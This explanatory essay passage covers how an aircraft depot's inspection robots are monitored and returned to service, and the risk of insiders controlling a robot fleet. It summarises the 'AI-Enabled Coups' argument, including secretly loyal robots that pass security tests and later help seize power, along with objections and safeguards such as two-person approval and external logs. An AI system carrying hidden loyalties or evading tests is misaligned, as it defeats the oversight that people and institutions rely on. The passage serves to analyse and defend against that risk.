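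The robots return to service one at a time. Each operates for a day at a distance from any aircraft while the monitor watches its traffic, and then inspects a test panel with known flaws. People recheck all of its work on the first real aircraft. The authorising official has to accept the remaining risk before the fleet returns to normal operation.

If a crash-reporting tool was the cause, the depot has lost several days to a program that was not malicious. It still has to find out what the tool sent, because a crash report can contain pictures of a military aircraft.

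### A few people in command of many robots

An insider with full control of the fleet manager could command every robot, change the records and lock out colleagues without needing to break in. The research organisation Forethought has argued that this kind of control over larger and more capable forces could threaten a government.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse, as members of an elite Soviet unit did in August 1991 when coup leaders wanted them to storm the Russian parliament building. If machines that obeyed only a leader replaced the soldiers, the leader would no longer need the soldiers' agreement. *AI-Enabled Coups* also warns that an AI developer could build secretly loyal military robots that pass security tests and later help to seize power.

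Forethought wants AI developers to set and enforce rules against such misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several institutions. It wants governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

One objection is that the need for human cooperation has been an unreliable safeguard, since soldiers have carried out many successful coups. This weakens the contrast with machines, but a safeguard that sometimes works is still worth keeping. Another objection is that a robot programmed to refuse unlawful orders might refuse lawful ones, or might have to decide which of two rival governments is legitimate. Buying from several suppliers doesn't solve this serious problem. Learned control models are also hard to check for secret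 loyalties, because testers can't try every situation that might trigger one.

The argument also depends on machines that could replace large numbers of soldiers and officials, and today's maintenance trials are nowhere near that. The few robots planned for Warner Robins are meant to inspect aircraft, and they depend on people to charge them, repair them and judge what they find. Someone who took control of all of them could damage aircraft and disrupt the depot, but could not hold a building against soldiers.

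Maintenance does give workers some power to refuse, though. In 1974, workers at a Rolls-Royce plant in East Kilbride, Scotland, refused to service engines from the Chilean Air Force's Hawker Hunters, the type of jet that had bombed the presidential palace in the 1973 coup. The engines stayed at the plant for about four years. Robots that could do the whole overhaul would remove that power, but no current robot can do it.

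A depot can limit an insider's power now by requiring two people to approve any command that moves the whole fleet or changes who has access to it, while letting anyone in the bay stop a robot. It can also send a copy of every log to an office outside the operators' chain of command, so that the person who gave an order can't erase the record of it.
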